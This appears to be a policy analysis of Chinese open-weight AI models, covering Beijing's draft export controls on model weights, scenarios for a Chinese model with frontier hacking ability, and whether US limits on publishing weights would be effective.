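Some observers took the draft as a sign that China was moving to stop exports of its AI, and they had reason to. In July Trivium China had already described Beijing as moving to restrict the spread of its open models. Officials had blocked the Manus sale, tightened the rules on overseas deals and limited travel by AI specialists. 荣 wrote that the draft began a new stage in which China put "technological sovereignty" first. A Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne as *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), described the draft as one of a series of moves to limit transfers of technology that Beijing considered vital.

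The Chinese government and its media rejected this interpretation. The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that updating the Catalogue would stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology. Yuyuan Tantian pointed out that the ministry had spent more words on what it would not control than on what it would. It also reported that officials had begun work on the draft in the first half of the year. Two lawyers who took part said the final version adopted many of the companies' suggestions.

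The draft mostly supports what state-linked media said, though they would have said it even if it were false. It is much milder than the legal experts' proposal, which would have barred public release of the most sensitive models or restricted them to China. A government that wanted to end open releases would be unlikely to promise them automatic licences. Open releases continued, and Yuyuan Tantian defended open weights with an argument American supporters also use, that they let many more people test models and build safety tools.

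Its claim that China, unlike the United States, does not discriminate between countries is weaker, because the ministry promised extra help with technology exports to members of the new World AI Cooperation Organization. That preference can affect private deals and training, but it has little effect on open weights, because nobody can limit published weights to member countries.

The draft seems to give Beijing a way to block the release of model weights, which it has not yet used. The same post that promised business as usual said the system would let the authorities carry out "targeted interception" of technology transfers that threatened national security. The draft contains most of what they would need to do this to a set of weights. The ministries would know about a release in advance, and the developer would need a licence. To stop the release, the ministries might only have to decide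 that the licence was not automatic, or that the model belonged on the prohibited list. The ministry did not say whether officials could refuse an automatic licence or on what grounds. It did say that it would keep adjusting the Catalogue. Its example was removing outdated technology, but it can also add or tighten entries.

Even before the draft controls, Beijing could stop a release by telling the company not to go ahead. A formal rule mainly makes this power easier to use selectively. Officials can hold back one model without announcing a change in their attitude to open source, and the company can tell its customers and investors that it is waiting for a licence. Breaking a published export rule would also be riskier for a company than ignoring informal advice. But a public rule lets companies argue that they have met its conditions, and the ministry would be somewhat embarrassed to refuse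 licences it had promised to issue immediately.

The draft weakens the assumption in the American debate that Chinese developers will keep publishing weights whatever anyone does. It does not show that they will stop, and as of December it was not known to have kept any model off the internet. But one ministry now expects advance notice of each major release from the largest Chinese developers, which strengthens the case for counting them as one holdout instead of several.

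## Whether Chinese openness would survive a Chinese lead

Chinese companies have published their best models while trailing the American frontier overall. If one of them took the lead, it would have more reason to keep its model closed for profit, and the government would have more reason to forbid publication. The first serious test of Chinese openness will probably come before then, when a Chinese company builds a model that can hack as well as Claude Mythos. By one measure, that test began in August 2026.

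### Why a follower publishes

In 2024 Zhipu, now called Z.ai, kept its flagship model closed. Li Zixuan, its director of product, said that DeepSeek-R1 changed the leadership's mind by showing that a company could become famous for an open model and still earn money from its API. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Li's description of this as expanding the cake before taking a bite. A little-known company gains users, investors and job applicants by publishing its model, and it loses few sales, especially if it lacks the chips to serve more customers.

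Openness may also have a technical benefit. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which attract more users. By March 2026 outsiders had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Luong thinks this openness helps Chinese developers stay close to the frontier despite their shortage of computing power.

A developer with the leading model can charge more because customers cannot get anything as good elsewhere. Publishing the weights would give its competitors the same model. As a rough example, suppose customers want 100 million tokens of output, but the developer only has enough chips to supply 20 million. It charges $15 per million tokens, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3 at launch, and spends $5 per million running the model. If it keeps the model closed, it makes $10 × 20 = $200.

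If it publishes the weights, other companies can supply the remaining 80 million. Suppose competition lowers the price to $12 and these hosts pay the developer 30% of their revenue. The developer makes $7 × 20 from its own customers and $3.60 × 80 from the hosts, or $428 in total. The table varies these assumptions:

| Developer's position | Closed | Open, hosts pay 30% | Open, hosts pay nothing |
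|---|---|---|---|
| Can serve 20% of demand | $200 | $428 | $140 |
| Can serve all of it, but loses half to hosts if open | $1,000 | $530 | $350 |
| Can serve 20%, and no rival has a model as good | $900 | $428 | $140 |

The last row assumes that a developer whose model has no equal could charge $50 per million tokens, as Anthropic did for Fable in July. If the developer published the weights, it could not keep that price, because the companies hosting the model would undercut each other. The running cost and the $12 price are invented, and the calculation leaves out any effect on fame and recruitment, but it suggests that a lead could make keeping the weights closed profitable even for a company that is short of chips.

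But a lead over American companies would not be enough for this. If another Chinese company published a model almost as good a month later, few customers would keep paying $50. Competition among Chinese developers therefore protects openness as long as several of them keep publishing. Once most had closed their models, the rest would have more to gain from closing theirs.

Some of these companies may care less about profit than the calculation assumes. On a July ChinaTalk podcast, Lily Ottinger, who had visited Moonshot, said its staff did not seem very concerned about making money. Jordan Schneider replied that OpenAI had been like that in 2021, before it needed a real business. He also said that Z.ai's share price had fallen 45% that month and that K3 had been bad news for the company. Investors who have lost that much may become impatient with free releases, whatever the founders believe.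 Alibaba's staff were divided over releases in January 2026, according to Chinese press reports that Cheung and Wang cite. Technical staff wanted to publish weights in full, while managers cared more about API revenue.

### Customers who want the file

Li gave another reason for publishing that would still apply if China took the lead. Many Americans will not send their data to a Chinese company's API, so Z.ai has to offer them something they can run themselves. Kendra Schaefer said more broadly on the Trivium China Podcast that businesses everywhere want cheap AI that they control and that American companies supply very little of it. The US order that shut off two Anthropic models in June probably increased this demand. Lawfare notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days and marketed it on "borderless access".

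A leading Chinese company could meet some of this demand without publishing its weights, by giving them privately to a foreign cloud company that would run the model on its own servers under contract. But China's draft export controls would make this harder than publishing, because they would grant automatic licences for open releases but require an ordinary licence for installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers. If the final rules keep that distinction, a leading Chinese company that wants foreign customers will have an extra reason to keep publishing its weights.

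### Meta and the companies that topped a ranking

Meta is the obvious example of a company that turned away from open release. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta could afford to publish Llama because selling access to models was not its business. Six months later he told investors that R1 had strengthened Meta's commitment to openness. Six months after that, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published, and the company pulled back. Public commitments to openness are therefore poor predictors of what a company will do.

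Meta's retreat does not fit the follower argument well, though, because Meta was not leading at the time. Llama 4 had disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Qwen was about to overtake Llama in downloads. If followers benefit from openness, Meta should have become more open. Zuckerberg's stated reason was safety. Meta was also spending enormous sums on AI, which gave it reason to want a return on its models, and it had its own data centres, so it had little need for other companies to host them. Meta is therefore a better guide to Alibaba or ByteDance than to Moonshot. Its retreat also suggests that a company can close its models for reasons of cost and strategy long before it takes the lead.

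Chinese developers have so far kept publishing weights after their models came first on particular tests. Within a day of its launch, Moonshot's K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known leaderboard for website coding, a first for a Chinese model, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Moonshot still published the weights, a day ahead of schedule. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 took first place on some global benchmarks in June, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), and Z.ai later published the weights of its stronger successor. In the autumn, K3.1 Pro passed some of the best American models on a general index, and Moonshot published its weights too.

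These releases are evidence against the idea that companies will close their models as soon as they lead in any area. But none of the three models had a clear general lead, and K3 sold for less than a third of Fable's price. By then, Moonshot and Z.ai had also added conditions for large hosts to their best models, so they were already trying to earn more from their open models. No Chinese company has yet had to choose between publishing a model and charging a market leader's price for it.

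### What might make Beijing stop releases

Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, argues that a country with a technological advantage can either guard it or spread it until others depend on it, and that China seemed to be choosing the first. The article appeared on 14 July, before Moonshot published K3 and before the draft controls promised automatic licences, so it looks premature as a description of 2026. It may still be right about what Beijing would do with a real lead. Beijing could let companies sell access through an API but withhold the weights, much as it restricts exports of battery know-how but not batteries.

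Chinese officials used a similar power over TikTok. Matt Sheehan recalled on ChinaTalk that when Washington was preparing to force a sale of the app, China added recommendation algorithms to its export-control list. This gave Beijing a veto over the sale but did not stop anyone abroad from using TikTok.

Webster considers four possible routes to a ban on open releases. He expects officials to act only when the risks they cannot otherwise reduce outweigh the economic and reputational benefits, and he doubts that some of the dangers foreigners worry about would meet this test.

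Webster thinks an uprising organised with a chatbot is an unlikely trigger for Chinese restrictions on open models, because the authorities watch Chinese platforms so closely. Schneider pointed out that this surveillance would not stop an opponent of the government who lives abroad and has a few million dollars from using an open model to steal embarrassing secrets and publish them. In 2012 the New York Times reported on the wealth of elite Chinese politicians without hacking anything, and Schneider thinks the reports changed officials' attitude to foreign news. Such a leak seems a more plausible trigger than an uprising.

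**Hacking.** Webster finds this trigger entirely possible, though officials have tolerated the risk so far. Hacking could also damage China's reputation. Webster compares the likely recriminations to those over Covid, and Ottinger imagined someone using a Chinese model to shut down a Chinese-built nuclear reactor in a country such as Pakistan. In the answers that CCTV News carried in October, the commerce ministry also said that tools for generating malicious code could harm both China and other countries if non-state groups obtained them.

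**Biological and chemical weapons.** Even a safe laboratory demonstration that a model could help design a pathogen might frighten Chinese leaders into action. Webster doubts that they would necessarily ban the publication of weights, but some Chinese scholars want a ban. Huang Li has proposed a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights would help someone learn how to make components of biological or chemical weapons.

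As long as American models are ahead, new dangers appear in them first, which gives Beijing early warning. This is mainly a reason for Beijing to wait before restricting open weights.

If Chinese models took the lead, officials would lose that early warning. They could also no longer argue, as a Z.ai engineer did to Cheung and Wang, that Chinese weights give the United States little it does not already have, because publishing a leading model would give American agencies and companies something better than their own. Ottinger thought Beijing would be more willing to allow a dangerous release if America were already well past that level, since nobody could then accuse China of starting the spread of dangerous models. By the same reasoning, Beijing would be less willing to allow a release if China reached that level first.

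Sheehan has also noticed that the Chinese government tends to crack down on technology companies when it feels confident and thinks it can do without them. It relaxed its control over them after ChatGPT made it feel behind, and it has felt more confident since DeepSeek's success. A lead would presumably make it even more confident, but officials who credit the companies with that lead might be reluctant to interfere.

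Some benefits of openness would survive a Chinese lead. Chinese government offices, banks and armed forces want models they can run offline on sensitive data, which Cheung and Wang give as one reason for official support. But Beijing could meet this demand by distributing weights only inside China, so the demand is a poor reason to expect that foreigners will keep getting the weights.

### Three scenarios for a Chinese Mythos

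In July 2026 four ChinaTalk writers imagined what would happen if Z.ai built a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos. They called the fictional model GLM 6.

In the "let it rip" scenario, Z.ai announces GLM 6 and posts the weights within hours. Security researchers soon find that the model can discover unknown software flaws. Businesses adopt it quickly, and Beijing decides that the gains justify the cyberattacks it enables. Beijing then starts testing later models for hacking ability before release, so even in this scenario openness survives only in a more restricted form.

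Aqib Zakaria thought this scenario plausible because K3 had come out without any visible official scrutiny. Schneider objected that the Chinese government's benefits from openness are diffuse, while the harm would fall on a security state that doesn't want to share hacking tools with everyone. Irene Zhang thought such a relaxed policy would be out of character for Beijing.

Their second scenario is modeled on Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave Mythos to defenders first. Ministries and state companies such as the electricity grid operator get GLM 6 and look for flaws in their own systems, while the security ministry looks for flaws to exploit abroad. Over several months, regulators extend access to provincial governments, large technology companies and then other Chinese firms. The public finally gets open weights for a weakened version, and Z.ai sells access to the stronger one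 through its API. Sheehan expected a similar sequence but thought it would eventually lead to full open-weight releases.

One objection is that the review might never end, because no official would want to take the blame for what happened after a release. Software owners can be very slow to fix flaws, and Ottinger mentioned serious ones in Microsoft's code that had gone unfixed for eight years. Z.ai would lose money during every week of delay, and it would have to share its best technology with competitors such as Alibaba. Kevin Xu doubted the comparison with Glasswing, because Anthropic started that project and chose its members, whereas a Chinese agency would do both in this case.

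In the last scenario, the government takes GLM 6 for its own use, including defence. Z.ai publishes a weakened version, develops new tools for the state and receives computing power taken from other developers, which may no longer publish their weights. The writers mainly objected that private companies had produced China's best models, and that the state's earlier crackdown had shown how easily it could damage those companies. Zakaria added that officials would first have to recognise that the model was exceptional. China also has few top AI researchers, and many have experience overseas, so the state might not trust them with secret work.

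Irene Zhang defended this scenario by pointing out that China kept its nuclear and satellite programmes highly classified for years and hid military factories in secret cities. She argued that an AI model would be easier to hide than a factory. She also cited official guidance from October 2025 that forbids putting state secrets into AI models not designed for them, which implies that some models are. The guidance is weak evidence for a seizure, since those models could be ordinary ones running on a classified network.

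The four writers gave these probabilities:

| Writer | Let it rip | Defenders first | State seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

On the podcast, Schneider said that he, Zakaria and Ottinger had each put the chance of seizure at 15%, but that is the average of their written figures. These are informal guesses by people who work together. Still, all four thought it more likely than not that the state would hold back a Mythos-class model at first, and none assumed China would be ahead of the United States.

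### The nearer test

Chinese developers can match Mythos's hacking ability without taking the overall lead, because it is a fixed target. Mythos Preview dates from early April 2026, so a developer six months behind would match it in early October. Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie predicted a Chinese equivalent before the end of 2026, and the think tank IAPS expected one in February 2027. An overall lead looks much further away. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which he thought put it two years behind.

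After K3's launch, Hogue-Spears wrote in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that no Chinese company had yet released a Mythos-class model. GLM-5.3 soon came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks, and Z.ai published the weights after two extra weeks of safety tests. There was no public sign of a programme to give Chinese defenders the model months before everyone else.

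This was closest to "let it rip", with a short delay. The draft controls that followed in October, with their entries on malicious code, resemble the end of ChinaTalk's story, but officials had started work on them before GLM-5.3 came out. The release is only slight evidence that openness will last, because American companies had been using Mythos Preview to repair their software for over four months and Washington had access to better models.

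The same limitation would apply to a Chinese model that fully matched Mythos. If Beijing blocked the release of the model's weights, that would be strong evidence that openness could not survive a lead, because Beijing would have more reason for caution if it were ahead. If Beijing allowed the release, that would show that it tolerates the spread of dangerous abilities America already has, but not that it would give away an advantage.

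### A threshold that follows the leader

The draft controls would apply to a leading Chinese model without any new decision by Beijing, because one of their tests is whether a model ranks among the world's ten most capable (DIGITIMES, *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents*, 2026). As Chinese companies rose in the rankings, more of their models would need licences.

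A developer below the draft's other thresholds could avoid the licence by waiting until ten better models existed. If Beijing stopped granting licences automatically, this rule would allow companies to publish older models while keeping their best ones closed. Foreigners would still get Chinese weights, but always for models some way behind China's best.

Ranking is a poor measure of danger, though. A small model specialised in biology might be dangerous but rank far below the top ten, while a harmless general model could need a licence. CNAS warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, officials will sometimes set the threshold in the wrong place.

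### What to watch for

A Chinese company with a clear general lead would probably delay publishing its full weights by at least some months, either by choice or on official advice. A permanent end to open releases is harder to predict, because older and weaker models would still bring China users and goodwill. Several developments would make a lasting closure more likely:

- Two or more leading developers keep their flagship models closed for several releases in a row. One company doing so once would mean little, since Alibaba did it and then changed its mind.
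- The wait between a model's launch and the publication of its weights grows from about two weeks, as with K3 and K3.1 Pro, to several months. Schaefer guessed that Beijing might create such a delay, with hosted access straight away and a strict security review before anyone could download the weights.
- The final Catalogue drops automatic licences for open releases, or officials treat a general-purpose model as a prohibited tool for writing malicious code.

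The best evidence that Chinese openness would survive a lead would be a Chinese company publishing its full model while it led the world by several months and had enough chips to serve its customers. Continued releases after a damaging attack on China that used Chinese open-weight models would also be strong evidence. The South Korean bank breaches that reportedly involved a DeepSeek model did not stop Moonshot from publishing K3.1 Pro in November, but the victims were not Chinese.

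Speeches in favour of open source should count for little as evidence. Even a steady flow of new weights would leave some doubt, because a company can publish a weakened model and keep a better one for itself or the state. Outsiders could look for indirect signs of this, such as a published model that does much worse at hacking than the hosted version, or new travel restrictions on a company's researchers.

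## What a US limit achieves while Chinese weights are available

A US ban on publishing weights keeps the public from downloading a more capable model only if an American developer would otherwise have published one better than any Chinese model available at the time. If the American model would have been weaker, people can download the better Chinese model instead. The value of a ban therefore depends on how often American developers would have been ahead of Chinese publishers, and for how long.

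### Three cases

Suppose a closed American model acquires some dangerous ability on 1 January 2027, such as breaking into an ordinary company's network without human help. Suppose also that Chinese open-weight models trail by six months, roughly the middle of the 2026 estimates, so that Chinese weights with the same ability come out on 1 July. A ban gains the time between the date when an American developer would have published such a model and the date when someone else does:

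months gained = other publisher's lag − American publisher's lag

Both lags run from 1 January. If the result is negative, the ban gains nothing.

In the first case, the best American open-weight developer is behind the Chinese ones and would have published a model with this ability on 1 September. By then, Chinese weights with the same ability have been available for two months, so a US ban makes no difference to anyone looking for it.

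Suppose Chinese open-weight models are six months behind the closed frontier, and an American company level with that frontier would have published its weights on 1 January. A ban would delay public access to a model that capable until 1 July, when Chinese developers release an equivalent. If the company were three months behind the frontier, the delay would be three months.

In the last case, Beijing orders Chinese companies to stop publishing new weights on 1 March 2027. The newest Chinese open models are then about as good as the closed models of September 2026, and they lack the dangerous ability. The slow American developer from the first case would be the first in the world to publish a model with that ability, so US law determines whether the public gets it in September 2027. If a European company is 18 months behind the frontier, the US ban delays public access by ten months. If nobody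 else is close, the ban prevents public access for as long as both governments keep their restrictions.

| Case | American release without a ban | Next release from elsewhere | Gain from a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| American open model behind the Chinese ones | 1 September 2027 | 1 July 2027 | None |
| American open model level with the closed frontier | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 | 6 months |
| Chinese halt, with the slow American developer | 1 September 2027 | 1 July 2028 | 10 months |

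The first and last cases involve the same American company and release date and differ only in Chinese policy. If the chance of a Chinese halt is 30%, a figure invented for illustration, banning this company's release has a 70% chance of gaining nothing and a 30% chance of gaining ten months, which averages to three months. A limit can therefore be worth having even if it will probably achieve nothing.

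Late 2026 looked most like the first case. EconoTimes estimated that Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, took 177 days to match Anthropic's Fable 5, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind a closed American model. On those figures, a ban on publishing Ergo would have gained no time. Even if Chinese models trailed by six months, it would have gained less than a week. In Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggested that the United States could have the smartest open models again in 2026, because OpenAI's gpt-oss had been so strong. But in the autumn, the open model closest to the frontier was still Chinese.

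The second case is unlikely because companies at the frontier earn most of their money from closed models. A company that publishes its best model is usually trying to catch up. The more realistic worry is that a rich American company two or three months behind the leaders will publish its weights to get attention. Banning that release would gain three or four months.

The calculation also has to compare models on the specific ability of concern, such as hacking. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before publishing K3.1 Pro, so an American model could be worse than K3.1 Pro in general and still be the most dangerous hacking model anyone could download. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 would be a better comparison for hacking, because no one has reported that it was weakened in this way.

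The value of the extra months depends on what defenders can do with them. American companies had more than four months to repair software with Claude Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 came close to its hacking ability. That helps only when owners fix flaws promptly, and some flaws are left alone for years. Six months may help very little against a biological weapon, since a defence could take years to develop. The gain also doesn't accumulate. In the second case, a ban that lasts ten years would still delay the public's access to each new ability by only six months.

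### The claim that a limit is futile

A limit would be futile for most of the models that American companies were publishing in 2026, but the argument for futility is weaker for models that don't exist yet. A law passed beforehand would already be in force if Beijing stopped releases or an American company decided to publish a frontier model after all. If Congress waited for either event before drafting one, it would probably be too late, especially since someone would challenge the law in court.

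Some people also use Chinese competition as an argument against regulating AI at all. Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States can't risk having rules at home because China will have none. China already regulated public chatbots, but it didn't regulate the publication of weights until October 2026, so the futility argument applies better to limits on publishing weights than to AI regulation in general. MacCarthy similarly thinks banning open models would be a terrible idea, but he would require their developers to reduce the foreseeable risks of ordinary use.

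A US limit on publishing weights would achieve little against dangers that Chinese weights already pose, but Congress could let the limit rise as Chinese models improve. The Biden administration's export rule exempted closed models that were less powerful than the most powerful published one. A similar exemption could restrict the publication limit to models whose dangerous abilities were clearly greater than those of the best weights already online. While Chinese weights kept up with American models, the law would forbid nothing and burden developers very little. If Chinese developers stopped publishing new weights, the law would apply as soon as American models clearly passed the old Chinese ones, without a new vote.

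One drawback of a moving limit is that CAISI would have to measure both the new American model and the best Chinese one before each major American release. Another is that Chinese developers would in effect set the American limit, and a careless one could raise it for everybody. If each company may go slightly beyond the last release, the permitted risk can grow substantially over several years. A fixed ceiling for the most dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, would prevent this, but the objection that US limits are futile would return if a Chinese company published a model that exceeded the ceiling.

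### The claim that a limit hands open models to China

The economic objection is that if American companies can't publish good weights, the rest of the world will build on Chinese ones. Schiffer explains in Just Security why this might be hard to reverse. Most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to build frontier models or to depend entirely on expensive closed ones, so they adapt open models to their own languages and laws. Once they have adapted Qwen, they have a reason to keep using it.

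Lambert's project tracks more than 1,100 language models that it considers representative. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which presents the project's data, found that cumulative downloads of Chinese models had overtaken those of American models by August 2025. By March 2026, the Chinese lead was more than 400 million downloads.

China's share of downloads depends heavily on how they are counted. A study by MIT and Hugging Face, summarised by Voronoi (2025), gave China 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025 and the United States 15.8%. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* describes a report, also based on Hugging Face data, that looked only at popular new models and gave China 44.2% and the United States 27.9%. China's share was about 8% larger than the US share in the first count and nearly 60% larger in the second. Hugging Face (2026) put China's share over the past year at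 41%.

Hugging Face also says that about half of all downloads on its site are of models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear country. Its two figures probably cover different sets of downloads or different periods, because together they would leave only about 9% for the United States and everywhere else.

| Who counted | What they counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
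| MIT and Hugging Face, in Voronoi | Downloads, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| The report in The Decoder | Downloads of popular new models | 44.2% (2.7 billion) | 27.9% (1.7 billion) |
| Hugging Face | Downloads over the past year | 41% | Not given |
| *The ATOM Report* | Cumulative downloads, November 2023 to March 2026 | More than 400 million ahead | Behind |

Downloads are a rough measure of use. An automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times, while a cloud company can download K3 once and serve thousands of customers from it. Requests through OpenRouter are closer to actual use. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Wang Zhiyuan, 2026) reports that American models had 76% of OpenRouter's traffic in September 2025. A year later, Chinese models handled 61.2 trillion tokens a week, about three times as many as American ones. But OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around on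 price, and its figures don't include large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The figures for start-ups are less reliable. The best-known one comes from Martin Casado of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who estimated in 2025 that about 80% of the start-ups he saw building on open models were using Chinese ones. People often repeat this as 80% of all start-ups, which is wrong because most start-ups use closed models. If a quarter of start-ups built on open models, his estimate would mean that 20% of all start-ups used Chinese weights. The estimate is also one investor's impression of companies that sought funding from him. The House committees that reported in November 2026 gathered better evidence that American companies use Chinese models, but they requested documents and briefings from only three companies and didn't produce a percentage.

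All the measures show the same shift, and it happened without a US limit. A ban on all American open weights would still make things worse by removing the remaining alternatives. A limit on only the most dangerous models would do much less damage. Few of the people behind those billions of downloads can run a model with trillions of weights, so most must be using smaller models, which such a limit would not affect.

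Another argument is that American open weights hurt American AI. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier AI. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. Even if Ball is right, a US limit wouldn't solve the problem he describes, because investors would still have to worry about cheap Chinese weights.

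### The claim that a limit slows Chinese developers

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that the United States undermines its own chip controls by letting companies publish weights. The controls are meant to keep China from getting the computing power to train a powerful model, but when an American company publishes the weights of such a model, anyone in China can download it.

The concern that American open weights help Chinese developers was reasonable when those developers were using Llama. It was much weaker by late 2026, because the best open weights were already Chinese and Chinese developers had little to gain from a worse American model. American developers were also benefiting from Chinese models. Thinking Machines, for example, trained Inkling partly on data from Kimi K2.5.

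Training methods are even harder to deny, because a ban on publishing weights would still let companies describe their methods in papers, as DeepSeek did with R1. To keep methods secret, the government would have to restrict scientific papers, conference talks and engineers' moves between companies. Courts would be much more hostile to those restrictions than to a rule about weights.

The denial argument is stronger in the second case, where an American company would publish a frontier model. Chinese developers could then distil it on their own computers, without creating fake accounts or risking being blocked. They could also build directly on the weights and skip much of the expensive training. A single release could close most of a six-month gap within weeks, and American chip controls would have done little good for that generation of models. The denial argument is therefore a decent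 reason not to publish frontier weights, but it gives little support for banning the publication of weaker models.

Chinese developers already learn from closed American models through their APIs, and a limit on publishing weights does nothing to stop this. Wang writes that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of such distillation. Khawam argues that export controls can still work if they apply at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious one, although they are becoming harder for Washington to use. After meeting Chinese officials in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

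Others doubt that denial works at all. Lawfare also calls it a fallacy that the United States can collect most of the profits from AI by keeping its best models from rivals. The June order against Anthropic somewhat supports Lawfare's view, since Z.ai used the interruption to advertise its own model. But customers' preference for a reliable supplier is weak evidence about whether denial slows Chinese engineers. To slow them, Washington would have to block both distillation and access to chips, and limits on open weights would add little.

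### The claim that Chinese weights are a poor substitute

The holdout argument depends on people being able to switch from American weights to Chinese ones. Critics reply that Chinese models come with hidden security flaws, censorship, awkward licences and high hardware costs. These are real problems for some users, but they mostly don't affect the people a limit is meant to stop.

A bank has good reason to worry that a Chinese model will write insecure code or obey malicious instructions hidden in a document. Someone using the model to attack the bank has less need to trust it, because they can tolerate some bad code and test an attack before using it.

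Political censorship in Chinese models matters to a newspaper or a school but hardly at all to a hacker. Retraining can also reduce it. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained to answer questions on subjects that China censors.

Licences deter only people who expect them to be enforced. Moonshot can ask for a share of Microsoft's revenue, but it can't enforce its licence against a criminal who has rented chips under a false name.

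Hardware is the one obstacle that affects everybody. K3 needs far more memory than a hobbyist has, but an American model of the same size would too. Hardware needs could still make a US limit useful for small models. Suppose an American company fit frontier hacking ability into a model that runs on one good graphics card, while the only Chinese model that could match it needed a rack of chips. A ban on publishing the American model would keep the ability from everyone who couldn't afford the rack. But Chinese companies publish good small models too, including Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, so any such gap might not last long.

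Chinese weights are a worse replacement for American ones for lawful users than for attackers. This weakens the case for a limit, which would burden businesses and researchers who can't easily switch, while the attackers it is aimed at can. But it also slightly weakens the claim that a limit would cede the global market to China, because some customers who lost American open weights would refuse Chinese ones and pay for a closed American model.

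Microsoft offered DeepSeek's R1 to its cloud customers while Washington was ordering civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, as Tao (2026) points out in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The two positions are compatible, since agencies can be more careful than ordinary businesses, but Microsoft's decision shows that a large American company thought the risks were manageable.

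### Bans on using Chinese weights

If Chinese weights make an American publication limit less effective, Washington could try to ban the Chinese weights too. Lawfare describes proposals from the summer of 2026 to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, alongside the sanctions that Bessent said were "on the table". Such measures would stop most American businesses from using the models, but not a ransomware gang in another country or an American criminal who already has the weights.

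The difference is easiest to see by asking who could still get what. The table assumes that American companies would otherwise publish the best open weights, since a limit on them has no effect on misuse if the Chinese models are already better:

| US policy | Law-abiding American business | Business abroad | Criminal with enough hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | Any open weights | Any open weights | Any open weights |
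| Limit on American publication | Chinese weights, after the lag | Chinese weights, after the lag | Chinese weights, after the lag |
| Ban on using Chinese weights | American weights | Any open weights | Any open weights |
| Both | Closed models and weaker American weights | Chinese weights, after the lag | Chinese weights, after the lag |

Banning the use of Chinese weights in addition to limiting US publication would not stop criminals or foreigners from using them. It would only take open models away from Americans who obey the law, including security teams that may need one to investigate an attack. The two policies also work against each other, because businesses that can't use Chinese weights will want more and better American ones, which a publication limit would forbid.

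A use ban might affect criminals indirectly, by making Chinese developers less likely to publish new models. Moonshot wants up to 30% of what American cloud companies earn from K3. If those companies couldn't host the model, Moonshot would have less money to train the next one and less reason to publish it. But Chinese developers also have customers in Asia, Africa and Europe, and they published frontier-class models before any American company agreed to pay for them, so an American use ban is unlikely to stop them from publishing more.

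A use ban can be justified for narrower reasons. A defence ministry can sensibly refuse to run software that a rival's companies trained, just as it refuses their telecoms equipment. Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, observes that Chinese weights show the limits of relying on developers to control safeguards. A use ban doesn't remove those limits, so hospitals, banks and software companies still need to prepare for attackers who have a capable model with no safeguards.

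### The claim that American restraint could lead to an agreement

The holdout problem would mostly disappear if the United States and China agreed not to publish the most dangerous weights. Supporters of a US limit sometimes say that the United States has to go first, because it can't credibly ask China to stop its companies from publishing while encouraging American ones to do so. The two governments resumed official talks on AI in 2026, and those talks give some evidence on whether such a deal is likely.

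In July, *US-China AI rivalry, part 1* (Li, 2026) listed open-source risks among the subjects of talks planned for September. Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents that threatened national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that chip controls were not on the agenda and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

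Six days later, at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese government wrote "AI". Neither announcement mentions open weights or the release of models.

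The governments also left the channel vague. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define what counts as an incident. In mid-November the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

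Wang suggests that a military scare led to the channel. CNN had reported on 18 September that American special-operations analysts used a chatbot that spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Forces were preparing to board it when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. Neither government has linked this episode to the channel, and Wang's evidence is mainly the order of the dates. If he is right, the channel is designed for quick explanations during a crisis. That is valuable but poorly suited to open weights, because an alert sent after a company publishes a dangerous model can't undo the release.

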